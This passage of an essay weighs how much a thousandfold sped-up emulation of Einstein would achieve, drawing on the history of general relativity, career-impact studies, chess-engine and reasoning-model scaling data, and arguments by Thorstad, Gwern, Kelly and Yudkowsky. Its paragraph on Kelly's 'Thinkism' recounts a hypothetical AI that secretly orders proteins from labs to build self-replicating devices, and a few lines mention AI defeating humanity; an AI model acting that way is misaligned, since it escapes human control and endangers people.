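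Davis similarly argued that a great novel comes from a lifetime of experience, not from pure thinking. If someone had sped up Jane Austen in 1813, she might have written *Pride and Prejudice* in a few minutes, but her next novel wouldn't necessarily have been *Emma*, let alone *Middlemarch* or *War and Peace*. Another commenter quoted Douglas Hofstadter, one of the original correspondents, who had written that every composer works in a kind of rut. Mozart could not break out of his and anticipate Chopin, and Hofstadter thought such limits were part of what makes a composer great.

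In reply, Aaronson asked what Davis would say if the fast Austen did write *Emma*, followed by a thousand unknown novels, and a jury of scholars who had grown up in a library without any Austen judged the new novels as good as the originals, or better. Davis would presumably be impressed, but he had doubted that Austen would write these books, and Aaronson's reply assumes that she does.

### Eight years to general relativity

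Historians know a great deal about how Einstein found general relativity, which makes it the best test of what he could do by thinking alone. He began in 1907, while he was a patent clerk in Bern. He hoped a new theory of gravity would explain why Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Einstein was no lone genius*, write that he started working in earnest only after he left the patent office in 1909. He came to think of gravity as the curvature of space and time, but he still needed field equations to state how matter produces that curvature, and he didn't know the mathematics to write them.

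In the summer of 1912 Einstein moved back to Zurich, where his old classmate Marcel Grossmann was now a professor of mathematics. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) relates that he asked Grossmann to find out whether a suitable geometry existed. Carl Friedrich Gauss, Bernhard Riemann and others had worked one out in the nineteenth century. That winter, in a surviving notebook, Einstein wrote down the field equations he would publish on 4 November 1915, but then abandoned them. In *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, Straumann (2011) judges that Einstein narrowly missed the final theory and that conceptual difficulties delayed him by about three years.

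*Arch and scaffold* (Janssen and Renn, 2015) explains why Einstein rejected the equations. To check that such equations agree with Newton's theory when gravity is weak, a physicist can choose coordinates in which the unwanted terms vanish. Physicists now use whichever coordinates suit the problem. Einstein treated the choice as part of the theory, so one choice had to work for everything. The one he tried worked for weak gravity but failed for rotating coordinates. He wanted to count the outward pull people feel on a merry-go-round as a kind of gravity, so he rejected the equations.

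In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, which historians call the *Entwurf*, or draft. Its field equations kept their form only in certain coordinate systems. With his friend Besso, an engineer, Einstein calculated what the theory implied for Mercury and got 18 seconds of arc instead of 43. In August Besso warned him that the theory also failed for rotation, but Einstein didn't listen. He had meanwhile found an argument that seemed to prove that equations valid in all coordinates could never determine the gravitational field, and this reconciled him to the draft. Besso suggested a way around that argument, but Einstein dismissed it.

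He defended the draft for two years. In September 1915 he checked the rotation problem again and found that Besso had been right. In October he found a mistake in the reasoning he had used to single out the draft's equations. He then published four papers in four weeks, which contained three successive versions of the new ones:

4 November: R_im = −κT_im

11 November: G_im = −κT_im

25 November: G_im = −κ(T_im − ½g_imT)

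T_im stands for the energy and momentum of matter, κ is proportional to Newton's gravitational constant, g_im describes distances in spacetime, and G_im measures its curvature. R_im is the part of G_im that Einstein had tried in the notebook. The first version held in many coordinate systems but not all. The second held in all of them, but only if T, a sum of certain components of T_im, was always zero, which required a speculative theory of matter. The last term in the third version made that assumption unnecessary.

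Einstein was in a hurry because the mathematician David Hilbert, who had heard him lecture on the draft that summer, was also looking for new equations. Hilbert presented his own on 20 November, five days before Einstein's final version. Page proofs found in the 1990s show that Hilbert's theory was then still restricted to certain coordinates, and that he removed the restriction before publishing in March 1916.

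Einstein's paper of 18 November derived the full 43 arcseconds for Mercury. Hilbert congratulated him and joked about how fast he could calculate. Einstein didn't mention that he had only adapted calculations he had done with Besso in 1913.

### How much of this was solitary thought?

| Period | What Einstein did himself | What came from other people |
|---|---|---|
| 1907–1912 | Linked gravity to accelerated motion, then to curved space and time | Hermann Minkowski's four-dimensional version of special relativity; Max Laue's textbook on it |
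| 1912–1913 | Decided what the equations had to achieve, and rejected nearly correct ones | Grossmann's mathematics; Friedrich Kottler's extension of Laue's methods to curved space |
| 1913–1914 | Defended the draft theory | Besso's calculations and warnings; a rival theory by Gunnar Nordström, which Adriaan Fokker helped to recast |
| 1915 | Found his mistakes and replaced the equations | Erwin Freundlich's astronomical data; competition from Hilbert |

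Einstein and Grossmann worked in the same city for about twenty months of the eight years, and Einstein did most of his work with Besso and Fokker in the same period. He spent perhaps four-fifths of the time working alone, but his solitary work accounts for a smaller share of the final theory, because he built on mathematics and physics that other people supplied.

This complicates Aaronson's timetable. His emulation starts with the physics of 1904, but Minkowski, Laue and Kottler did their work between 1907 and 1912, in response to Einstein's 1905 paper. The emulation would have to do that work itself or wait for them. It could learn the geometry without Grossmann, since the main papers were already in print. If it needed him, and he spent only three months on the problem, general relativity would take at least three months instead of a few days. Three months would still be about forty times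 as fast as the real Einstein.

The three-year delay is better evidence for Aaronson. A speedup of 1,000 times would shorten it to 26 hours. Einstein moved past the draft theory by rechecking his own calculations, and he needed no new experiment. But Janssen and Renn do not think he could have just skipped the delay. In their account, he needed the draft theory, and the people who helped him develop it, to see how the abandoned equations could make physical sense.

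### Three decades on a unified theory

Einstein spent much of the rest of his life trying to combine gravity and electromagnetism in a single theory, which he hoped would also resolve the puzzles of quantum mechanics. Begun (2015) quotes the physicist John Wheeler, who called general relativity "only an outlying ridge" on the way to this goal. Einstein never reached it, and no one has yet found a theory that unites all the forces.

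*Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (Sauer, 2019) describes one attempt at such a theory. In January 1923, on a ship home from Japan, Einstein had an idea for extending a theory of Arthur Eddington's and wrote a paper about it. On 13 January he found a mistake. After twenty pages of calculation he thought he had fixed it, and by 22 January he had a revised paper, which he posted to Berlin from Suez. This took about two weeks, which would be twenty minutes for an Einstein sped up 1,000 times. Sauer says the same pattern recurred many times. Some 1,800 pages of calculations survive from the late 1920s onwards. Historians have hardly begun to decipher them, so they may yet find something of value.

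Einstein's own success may have misled him. In later life he insisted that he had found the equations of general relativity by looking for the most natural mathematics, and he used this to justify looking for a unified theory in the same way. Janssen and Renn studied his papers and call this account highly misleading, because he had relied heavily on physical arguments. If they are right, he spent thirty years following the wrong lesson from his greatest discovery, and a faster Einstein could have followed it for the equivalent of nine hundred years.

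But Einstein's later decades were more productive than 4gravitons suggests when he says he has never seen anyone cite Einstein's work from that time. Physicists constantly cite the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics. In 1936 Einstein also published a paper on how a star's gravity can act as a lens, and gravitational lensing is now an important tool in astronomy. Sauer notes that Einstein had done equivalent calculations more than twenty years earlier.

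### What scientific careers show

One career is weak evidence of how a mind changes over time. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least twenty years. They measured each paper by the citations it received in its first ten years, and found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Physicists seldom produce their most cited paper late in life, but only because they publish fewer papers then.

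To explain this, Sinatra and colleagues proposed a simple model. A paper's citations c are the product of two numbers:

c = Q × p

Here p is the potential of the project, which is a matter of luck and has the same distribution for everyone. Q is the scientist's ability to make something of a project, and it hardly changes over a career. For 95% of the scientists tested, Q differed between the first and second halves of their papers by no more than chance would produce.

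The model can also estimate the effect of Aaronson's speedup. The logarithm of p follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.96. The best of 100 papers typically lies 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100,000 papers about 4.4. This difference of 1.9 standard deviations multiplies the citations of the best paper by e^(0.96 × 1.9), or roughly six. In the table, the first two columns of citations come from Sinatra and colleagues, and the last comes from this calculation.

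| Scientist | Best of 100 papers | Best of 200 papers | Best of 100,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability (Q = 1.2) | 30 citations | 37 | about 180 |
| High ability (Q = 10) | 250 citations | over 300 | about 1,500 |

On these figures, Davis was right about his mediocre scientist of 1910. Even at a thousand times the speed, a scientist with low Q would not match the best paper that a very able one writes at normal speed. The able scientist gains more, but his best paper would get only six times the citations for a thousand times the work. The fast scientist would also write about a thousand papers as good as his best at normal speed. This calculation extends the model far beyond its data and treats citations as a measure of quality, though they are only a rough one.

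The steady Q suggests that ability doesn't wear out with experience, so an emulation that never aged and kept up its output might do its best work in its eight-hundredth year. But the study leaves out people who stopped publishing, and some of them may have stopped because they ran out of ideas. The people it covers also had colleagues who kept giving them new problems. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than its colleagues would rarely get new problems from them, and p might fall as the mind used up the good ones.

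Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, found that a scientist's most successful papers tend to come close together. About 90% of the 20,040 scientists they studied had at least one hot streak, a period when their work was clearly better than usual, and 68% of those who had a streak had only one. A streak typically lasted 3.7 years and could start at any point in a career. Scientists did not publish more during it.

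How many streaks an ageless mind would have depends on what causes them. If streaks arrive at random, at a little over one per twenty years of work, a mind with a thousand years to work could expect fifty or sixty. If a streak comes from one good idea that a person happens on and then exhausts, later ones may be much rarer. Liu and colleagues' data cannot settle this because they cover only careers of ordinary human length.

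### Is it radical to expect so little?

Aaronson accepted that the Einstein of 1905 to 1917, given a thousand years and all of modern knowledge, might have added little to physics and written a thousand times as many tracts on world government. But he called this view "a radical, non-obvious position" and denied that it was a reasonable default.

The position does not seem radical if a single Einstein thinks without interruption from 1904, since the real Einstein spent thirty years on the wrong track. It is much harder to defend if he has modern knowledge, as Aaronson specified in this reply. The Einstein of 1917 had not yet committed himself to pursuing a unified theory or opposing quantum mechanics, and he would find plenty of new problems in a century of later physics.

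An emulation's owners can also save a copy and start again, which is impossible with a person. They could run the Einstein of 1905 a hundred times for ten years each, with a different problem every time, instead of running him once for a thousand years. Each run would take less than four days. A rut would last ten years at most, and the next copy could read about it and avoid it.

Mateus Araújo, another commenter, thought Pinker was unfairly changing the standard for superintelligence. He agreed that Einstein had wasted decades, but he would still count finding both theories of relativity in a couple of hours as superintelligence. That is enough for the existence proof, but the larger claim, that fast minds would dominate the world's intellectual life, also depends on what Einstein would do with the other 950 years.

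### A community of fast thinkers

Aaronson based that larger claim on the community of fast thinkers he had proposed to Davis. Later in the thread he imagined a billion processes, each with the insight of a leading mathematician or physicist, all in contact with each other. He said he was still waiting for someone to explain why they would not take over all important intellectual and artistic work.

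4gravitons, who also preferred a community, pointed out that a century of Einstein would not have found the Standard Model, the modern theory of particles and forces, but a century of physicists did. The history of general relativity suggests that the members should differ from each other. When Einstein got stuck in 1915, he asked Freundlich for help from someone with "unspoiled brain matter". A thousand copies of Einstein would have shared his assumptions about coordinates. (A different mind is no guarantee either, since Freundlich couldn't help and Einstein had ignored Besso.)

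Davis was not impressed by a faster community. If someone played a videotape of all human history at a thousand times the speed, he wrote, everything would happen a thousand times as fast, and "So what?" He had already complained in a review of Bostrom's book that running faster only saves time. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that saving time is what makes such a system powerful. Someone who travelled a thousand years into the past with modern technology might gain great wealth and power, and a small group of AI scientists working a million times faster than people would have a similar advantage over everyone else.

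Davis is right that a replay contains no discovery that the original lacked, and Hutter pointed out that if everything sped up together, nobody inside would notice. But in Aaronson's scenario the rest of the world stays at normal speed. At a factor of 1,000, people outside would receive a century's worth of theoretical work in five weeks. A sped-up community that started today would also go on to do work that no one has done yet. Davis's remark is therefore an argument against the idea that speed adds a new kind of ability, but a community can outpace everyone else without a new kind of ability.

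His comparison does highlight that the physicists who found the Standard Model had students as well as accelerators. Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins more because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it than because it converts them. A fixed group of ageless geniuses couldn't change its views that way. The simulated population that 4gravitons proposed avoids the problem because it produces new geniuses over time. Raising one for 25 subjective years would take about nine days, but it would require simulating a childhood as well as a brain.

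## How much does extra thinking time improve an answer?

Pinker also doubted on mathematical grounds that a faster Einstein would find much more than the real one did. In his answer on Aaronson's blog, he argued that the number of possible scientific theories must grow exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would be "a rounding error" in the time it took to find a correct theory.

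### A blind search

Suppose a scientist writes every theory as a string of ones and zeros. There are two theories one bit long, four that are two bits long and 2ⁿ that are n bits long. She tests them one after another, shortest first, with no idea which are promising. Say she gets through everything up to 40 bits in a year, which means about 70,000 theories a second. If she works a thousand times faster, she tests a thousand times as many, and 1,000 is very nearly 2¹⁰:

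2⁴⁰ × 1,000 ≈ 2⁵⁰

So in the same year she reaches theories 50 bits long instead of 40. The extra 10 bits are little more than one letter of ordinary computer text. If the right theory is 100 bits long, she needs about 10¹⁸ years at normal speed and 10¹⁵ at the higher speed, both far longer than the universe's age of about 10¹⁰ years.

John Lawrence Aspden, a commenter under the debate, objected that the gain would be more than a rounding error, because the search would run a thousand times faster. He and Pinker are both right, because the speed-up divides the time for any particular theory by 1,000, however long the theory is, but adds little to the range of theories she can reach before she gives up. A theory that would have taken her a thousand years now takes one year, but a theory that would have taken 10¹⁸ years still takes 10¹⁵, which is far too long for the speed-up to matter.

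### A search with shortcuts

Einstein did not search blindly, and Aaronson's reply was that the emulation would have his talent for shortcuts before anyone sped it up.

A simple model shows what shortcuts do to the arithmetic. Suppose good judgement lets a physicist dismiss many possibilities at each step, so that finding a theory of n bits takes bⁿ trials, where b is smaller than 2. A thousandfold speed-up then extends the physicist's reach by

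log 1,000 ÷ log b

bits. That is 10 bits when b is 2, about 72 when b is 1.1 and nearly 700 when b is 1.01. Speed is therefore worth much more to a mind that already searches well.

Chess programs show how much a small change in b can matter. Stockfish, one of the strongest, looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and its programmers keep finding better ways to skip unpromising branches. According to *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish project, version 10 has to examine about 338 times as many positions as version 17 to search 49 levels deep. Yet each extra level multiplies the newer version's work by a number only about 11% smaller, and the saving compounds over 49 levels. (The two versions don't examine a level equally thoroughly, so this does not make version 17 as good as a version 10 that runs 338 times faster.)

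Pinker similarly wrote that progress depends on searching the tiny region where true theories are likely to lie, and that this takes quality as well as speed. But nobody in the debate denied that Einstein had the quality, so the exponential argument does not undermine the claim that a fast copy of him would find relativity in days. It does raise a problem for how much more the copy would discover in the rest of the year. If b is above 1 even for Einstein, each further theory takes him a growing multiple of the effort, and his returns to thinking time fall. How fast they fall has to be measured, because the value of b for a physicist cannot be derived from mathematics.

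### Longer searches in chess

Chess is the easiest place to measure this, because an experimenter can give an unchanged program more time and count its wins. The Elo scale expresses the result in points. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score, with draws counting half, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 rating points means odds of ten to one. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts an average club player at around 1,500 and players of national standard above 2,000.

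Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small chess program for two and a half days. The finished program then played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13 at each of several search budgets, while Stockfish's own search was limited to a fixed size.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain from ten times the search | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
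| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

The program rated 1,658 when it did no search and played the move that looked best at first sight. It gained 795 points between 100 searches and 100,000, an increase by Aaronson's factor of 1,000. That is enough for an expected score of about 99% against the 100-search version. Each rating has a margin of error of roughly 50 points either way, so the big drop after the first step is real, but the difference between 189 and 137 may be chance. Braun also ran several searches in parallel at the two largest budgets, which probably weakened the program slightly.

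A larger experiment shows more clearly that extra thinking time brings diminishing returns. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. At each time setting, Obscuro played 10,000 games against a copy of itself that had half as much time.

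| Time per move | Score against the copy with half the time | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 second | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 second | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 second | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 second | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 seconds | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |

The six doublings add up to about 207 points, which gives the program with 64 times as long to think an expected score of 77%. Four more doublings would give it 1,024 times as long. Even if each still added 16 points, the total would be only about 270, a third of what Braun's program gained.

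Ordinary Stockfish falls between the two. In an older test in *Useful data*, a copy with about eight minutes a game won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5 against a copy with one minute. That is a gain of 218 points, or 73 per doubling. Other results on the same page imply a gain of about 390 points from ten seconds to eighty, so here too the first doublings gained the most. The gains may eventually vanish. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a chess-programming forum thread, Uri Blass wrote that a doubling used to gain about 70 points and now gains the top programs almost nothing. He gave no data, but the idea is plausible, because chess is probably a draw with best play, and two programs that nearly always find the best moves can't win many more games by thinking longer.

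Historical data give similar figures. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on 200 points. At these rates, 1,000 times the computing power would add 600 to 726 points. This is weaker evidence about how much a fixed mind would gain from extra time, because the programs changed along with the computers.

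Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, found an explanation for these steady gains. In his experiments with a program called Belle, looking one half-move further ahead added about 200 rating points on average. Each extra half-move multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor, so exponentially faster computers produce a steady rise in rating, as *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* points out. If that factor is six, which is about the lowest that the classic method of pruning the search tree can achieve, a thousandfold speed-up lets a program see about four half-moves further. A game may last eighty half-moves, so four more would be negligible by Pinker's standard. Yet at Thompson's rate they add some 770 points, and the faster program would score nearly 99% against the slower one.

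Better methods can improve an answer more than a lot of extra time does. In very short games, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well. When the time limit is six times longer, it needs about sixteen times as long. So the older program's handicap grows as both get more time, much as Davis's mediocre scientist would fall further behind Einstein if someone sped them both up.

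### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. They can work on a much wider range of problems than a chess program can. An operator can give them more thinking time by letting the chain run longer, or by collecting many separate attempts and choosing among them.

*Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which introduced OpenAI's model o1 in September 2024, gave an early measurement using that year's AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad team. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a trained scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts. Making 1,000 attempts instead of one thus cut the error rate from 26% to 7%, though part of the improvement came from the scoring program. Three months later, OpenAI's o3 solved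 75.7% of a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power, a gain of about 1.6 percentage points per doubling.

Both experiments added more attempts, which is not quite the same as one long train of thought. Muennighoff and colleagues tested longer thought directly in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, they replaced the stop signal with the word "Wait", which made it go back over its work. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers out of 30. Accuracy levelled off after about six such extensions, and further ones tended to send the model into loops, much like Vinge's repeating tape.

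Thinking for longer can even make an answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues built problems on which several leading models did worse as their reasoning grew longer. In one type, the question is how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but the text also includes an irrelevant probability about their varieties. Models that reasoned for longer were more likely to try to use the probability. The researchers designed the problems to expose this fault, so the results don't show that it is common, but they do suggest that extra time helps only a thinker that can notice its own mistakes.

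These results don't show a general limit, because the point where the curve flattens depends on the model, and developers have since trained models to make good use of much more thinking time. Exam scores also have to level off because they can't exceed 100%, so a model that has stopped improving on an exam may still gain a lot from extra thinking time on harder problems.

### People and AI agents on the same research tasks

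Exam questions take minutes, but the emulated Einstein would work on one problem for subjective years. The closest measurements to this come from experiments that compared people and AI agents on the same research tasks at several time limits.

RE-Bench, a November 2024 study by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, is the best-known comparison of agents and human experts given equal time. Its seven tasks came from machine-learning research and included making a program run faster and repairing a damaged language model. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over separate attempts, they scored twice as high. Yet the agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times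 as fast as the experts.

OpenAI found the same pattern in *PaperBench* (2025), where the task is to produce a working reproduction of a recent machine-learning paper. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 agent made most of its progress in the first hour and then stalled at about 27% of the available marks. People who had or were studying for machine-learning doctorates started more slowly but overtook the agent after about a day and reached 41% after 48 hours, counting their best attempts.

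These agents are obsolete, and newer ones keep making progress for much longer, so the crossing points are out of date. The comparison still matters because it shows that an agent can work fast without being able to make good use of extra time. The agents soon stopped improving, while the experts kept learning about the problem as they worked and so had something new to try in the eighth hour.

This helps Aaronson's case, because his emulation is a copy of a person. If it improves with time as people do, it would gain as much from extra time as the experts did, but a thousand times faster. It would do 32 hours of work in less than two minutes, plus the time its test programs need to run. But 48 hours is far shorter than a thousand years. No experiment has followed one person on one problem for even a decade, and the history of Einstein's unified theory suggests that people's gains from extra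 time can level off too.

### What a factor of 1,000 buys

How much an answer improves when a mind spends a thousand times longer on it depends on the shape of the curve relating answer quality to thinking time.

| Returns | Formula | Effect of 1,000 times the thinking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Q = at | Multiplies Q by 1,000 | Checking a long list of separate cases |
| Logarithmic | Q = a + b log₂ t | Adds about 10b | Stockfish at a steady 73 points per doubling would gain about 730 |
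| Levelling off | Q = L − c/t | Closes almost all of the gap to the limit L, and never passes it | An exam on which the model already scores 90% can yield ten more points at most |

A search for one big discovery may follow more than one of these curves. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a million, a thousand attempts raise the chance of success to about one in a thousand, and the gain is almost proportional to the number of attempts. When p is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts raise the chance to 63%, and each further attempt adds noticeably less. When p is a half, there is little left to gain after the first few attempts. When p is zero, because the mind is looking in the wrong place or lacks the idea it needs, no number of attempts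 will help. Much of the disagreement about the emulated Einstein's remaining centuries is about whether p was small or zero for the problems he failed to solve. Repeated attempts by a single mind are also seldom independent, since it tends to make the same mistake again.

These curves describe how much an answer improves with more thinking time, not how soon the mind reaches an answer it would have found anyway. Aaronson's timetable for relativity therefore doesn't depend on the returns to thinking time, but his claim that sped-up minds would come to dominate intellectual life requires those returns to stay reasonably high.

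Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, observed in a comment on Aaronson's post that nearly every graph of what AI models can do has a logarithmic scale for model size, so a model ten times bigger is usually somewhat better but not ten times better. He was talking about model size, not thinking time, but the measurements above follow a similar pattern.

### Thorstad and Gwern on diminishing returns

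The philosopher David Thorstad built a general argument on this pattern in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), where he argues against the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Two of his five reasons for doubt concern the returns to thinking.

Thorstad first argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy ones are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In computer chips, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems and not in the researchers, so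 machines would face it too.

Thorstad also argues that performance grows more slowly than computing power. He cites Thompson, Ge and Manso, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

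Thorstad is surely right about the transistors, but whether growth counts as linear depends on the unit. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average, which is linear growth. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, this also means that their odds of beating a fixed opponent grew exponentially, by about 24% a year. Computing power grew by 38% a year over the same period, so the odds grew more slowly than computing power, as Thorstad would expect. But he challenges his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and these odds are one, although nobody would call them a measure of intelligence.

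Thorstad's figure for chips also does little damage to Yudkowsky's halving series. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014 while the research required rose eighteenfold, each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. The series would break only if that requirement doubled each time. At 14%, it would still end, after a little under five years instead of four, if we ignore factories and physical limits, which are among Thorstad's other objections. In a comment on Riley Harris's summary of the paper, one reader wrote that standard economic models predict ever faster growth despite strong diminishing returns, provided AI can do most work and its output can pay for more AI. Another replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, and only asked for a strong argument that growth will overcome them.

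The essayist Gwern Branwen had already answered a blunter version of the case, in which even very capable machines would do only slightly better than people because many problems are exponentially hard. His *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out the argument in eight steps and rejects the first five. Two of his replies matter most here.

The theorems about exponential difficulty usually concern exact answers to the worst possible cases. The standard example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. In the worst case the work grows exponentially with the length of the list, but programmers have found the exact best route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 that is within 0.05% of the best. Physicists also make good use of approximations, such as Newton's theory of gravity. And for many problems, the work grows less steeply than it does for Pinker's. If it grows with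 the square of a problem's size, a thousandfold speed-up lets the same mind handle a problem about 32 times as large, and if it grows with the cube, ten times as large.

The other reply is that small advantages can have large consequences, especially in a contest. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2,882, with the best chess program of 2016, at about 3,358. The Elo formula gives the program an expected score of 94% in one game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. He makes the same point about brains. A person has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and each extra neuron may well have brought less than the one before, but people can do things cats can't, such as travel to the moon. He also quotes Aaronson's earlier remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly,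 as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours.

Gwern's argument about complexity theory is convincing. The theory rules out an omnipotent mind but doesn't establish how far above the human level a mind could rise. However, he lists ways a machine might escape diminishing returns without measuring how often it would. He concedes that setting a limit would require a much more detailed analysis, and surely predicting dominance would too. His examples also come mostly from contests, where a slightly better player wins the whole game. In physics, someone who thinks slightly better may still not find the right theory.

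Thorstad's evidence, however, is about explosive growth, while a sped-up Einstein needs only a fixed speed-up of 1,000 times. If a community of such minds ran into a fortyfold fall in productivity like the one in drug research, it would still be 25 times as productive as the original researchers until it used up the next set of easy discoveries. It would easily outpace everyone else for a while, but that wouldn't support a forecast that it would keep making a thousand years of progress every year.

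How long such a lead lasted would also vary by subject. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that predicting further ahead can take exponentially more effort but, like Hutter, finds no reason to place people near the limit. He cites research showing that experts often see at once what matters, while novices reason carefully and still do badly because they don't know what to take into account. Experts acquire this skill through practice with good feedback, and some occupations offer very little of it. In a 1992 review that Sotala cites, the psychologist James Shanteau listed physicists, mathematicians and chess masters among the professions whose experts perform well, and court judges, stock brokers and intelligence analysts among those whose experts do not. If that division is right, a thousand extra years of thinking would have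 improved Einstein's physics more than his plans for a world government.

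## How much of science has to wait for experiments?

In much of science, someone has to build an instrument, grow cells or follow a group of patients for years before there is anything new to think about, whereas a chess player can see everything relevant to the next move and an exam question normally contains the facts needed to answer it. Pinker raised this point in his answer on Aaronson's blog, and it is his strongest objection to the claim that fast minds would dominate intellectual life.

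He wrote that particle accelerators, space probes, wet labs and clinical trials produce data at a rate set by the world. He granted that strokes of genius can make discovery quicker, but concluded that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." He added that experiments also show scientists which theories are worth exploring. If he is right, a mind that gets far ahead of the data may pursue the wrong theories and have no way to test them. For example, Einstein was trying to unite gravity with electromagnetism in the 1920s, before physicists had theories of the two forces that act inside atomic nuclei.

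Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had made a similar objection in 2008 in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering a scenario in which an AI passes the human level, works out within hours how to design proteins, and emails rush orders to laboratories that make them. The parcels arrive two days later, and their contents assemble themselves into a device that builds more advanced devices. Kelly imagined such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said "not much" would happen the next day. He argued that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading the existing literature, and that the necessary experiments take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism can't be hurried.

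Kelly also wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. That is too strong, since general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured in the nineteenth century. The protein example supports both sides. By 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins without a new experiment for each one, but it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

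### Amdahl's law

Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science, so the disagreement is about how much. Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of question, named after Gene Amdahl, a designer of IBM mainframes. Suppose that thinking takes up a share f of a project and becomes s times faster. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the thinking now takes f/s and everything else still takes 1 − f:

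overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With s = 1,000, the formula gives these results:

| Share spent thinking (f) | Overall speed-up | New length of a ten-year project | Limit if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 years | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 1 year | 10 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 40 days | 100 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1 week | 1,000 |

A scientist can get half the benefit of a thousandfold speed-up only if waiting takes up no more than a thousandth of the original project, which is less than four days in ten years. Aaronson's timetable for general relativity includes no waiting. If Einstein's decade had included a month of waiting that nothing could shorten, the emulation would need about five weeks instead of a few days, but it would still be about a hundred times as fast as Einstein.

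Most of the benefit also comes from the early part of the speed-up. When f is 0.9, thinking ten times faster makes the project 5.3 times as fast, thinking 100 times faster makes it 9.2 times as fast, and thinking 1,000 times faster adds little more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to be catastrophically dangerous, accept this reasoning up to a point. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

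Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can end, but a scientist can work on several at once. A ten-year project might consist of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments. A mind sped up by Aaronson's factor of 1,000 would finish the thinking in 3.3 days. During the year of experiments, it could do the thinking for about 110 similar projects, and if it kept them all going, it would complete one every 3.3 days. Each project would still take just over a year, but the mind's total output would rise by the full factor of 1,000. This would require enough laboratories to run all the experiments at once, and no project could depend on the results of another. Pinker's remark about experiments guiding theory suggests that projects often would depend on each other.

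### What to do while waiting

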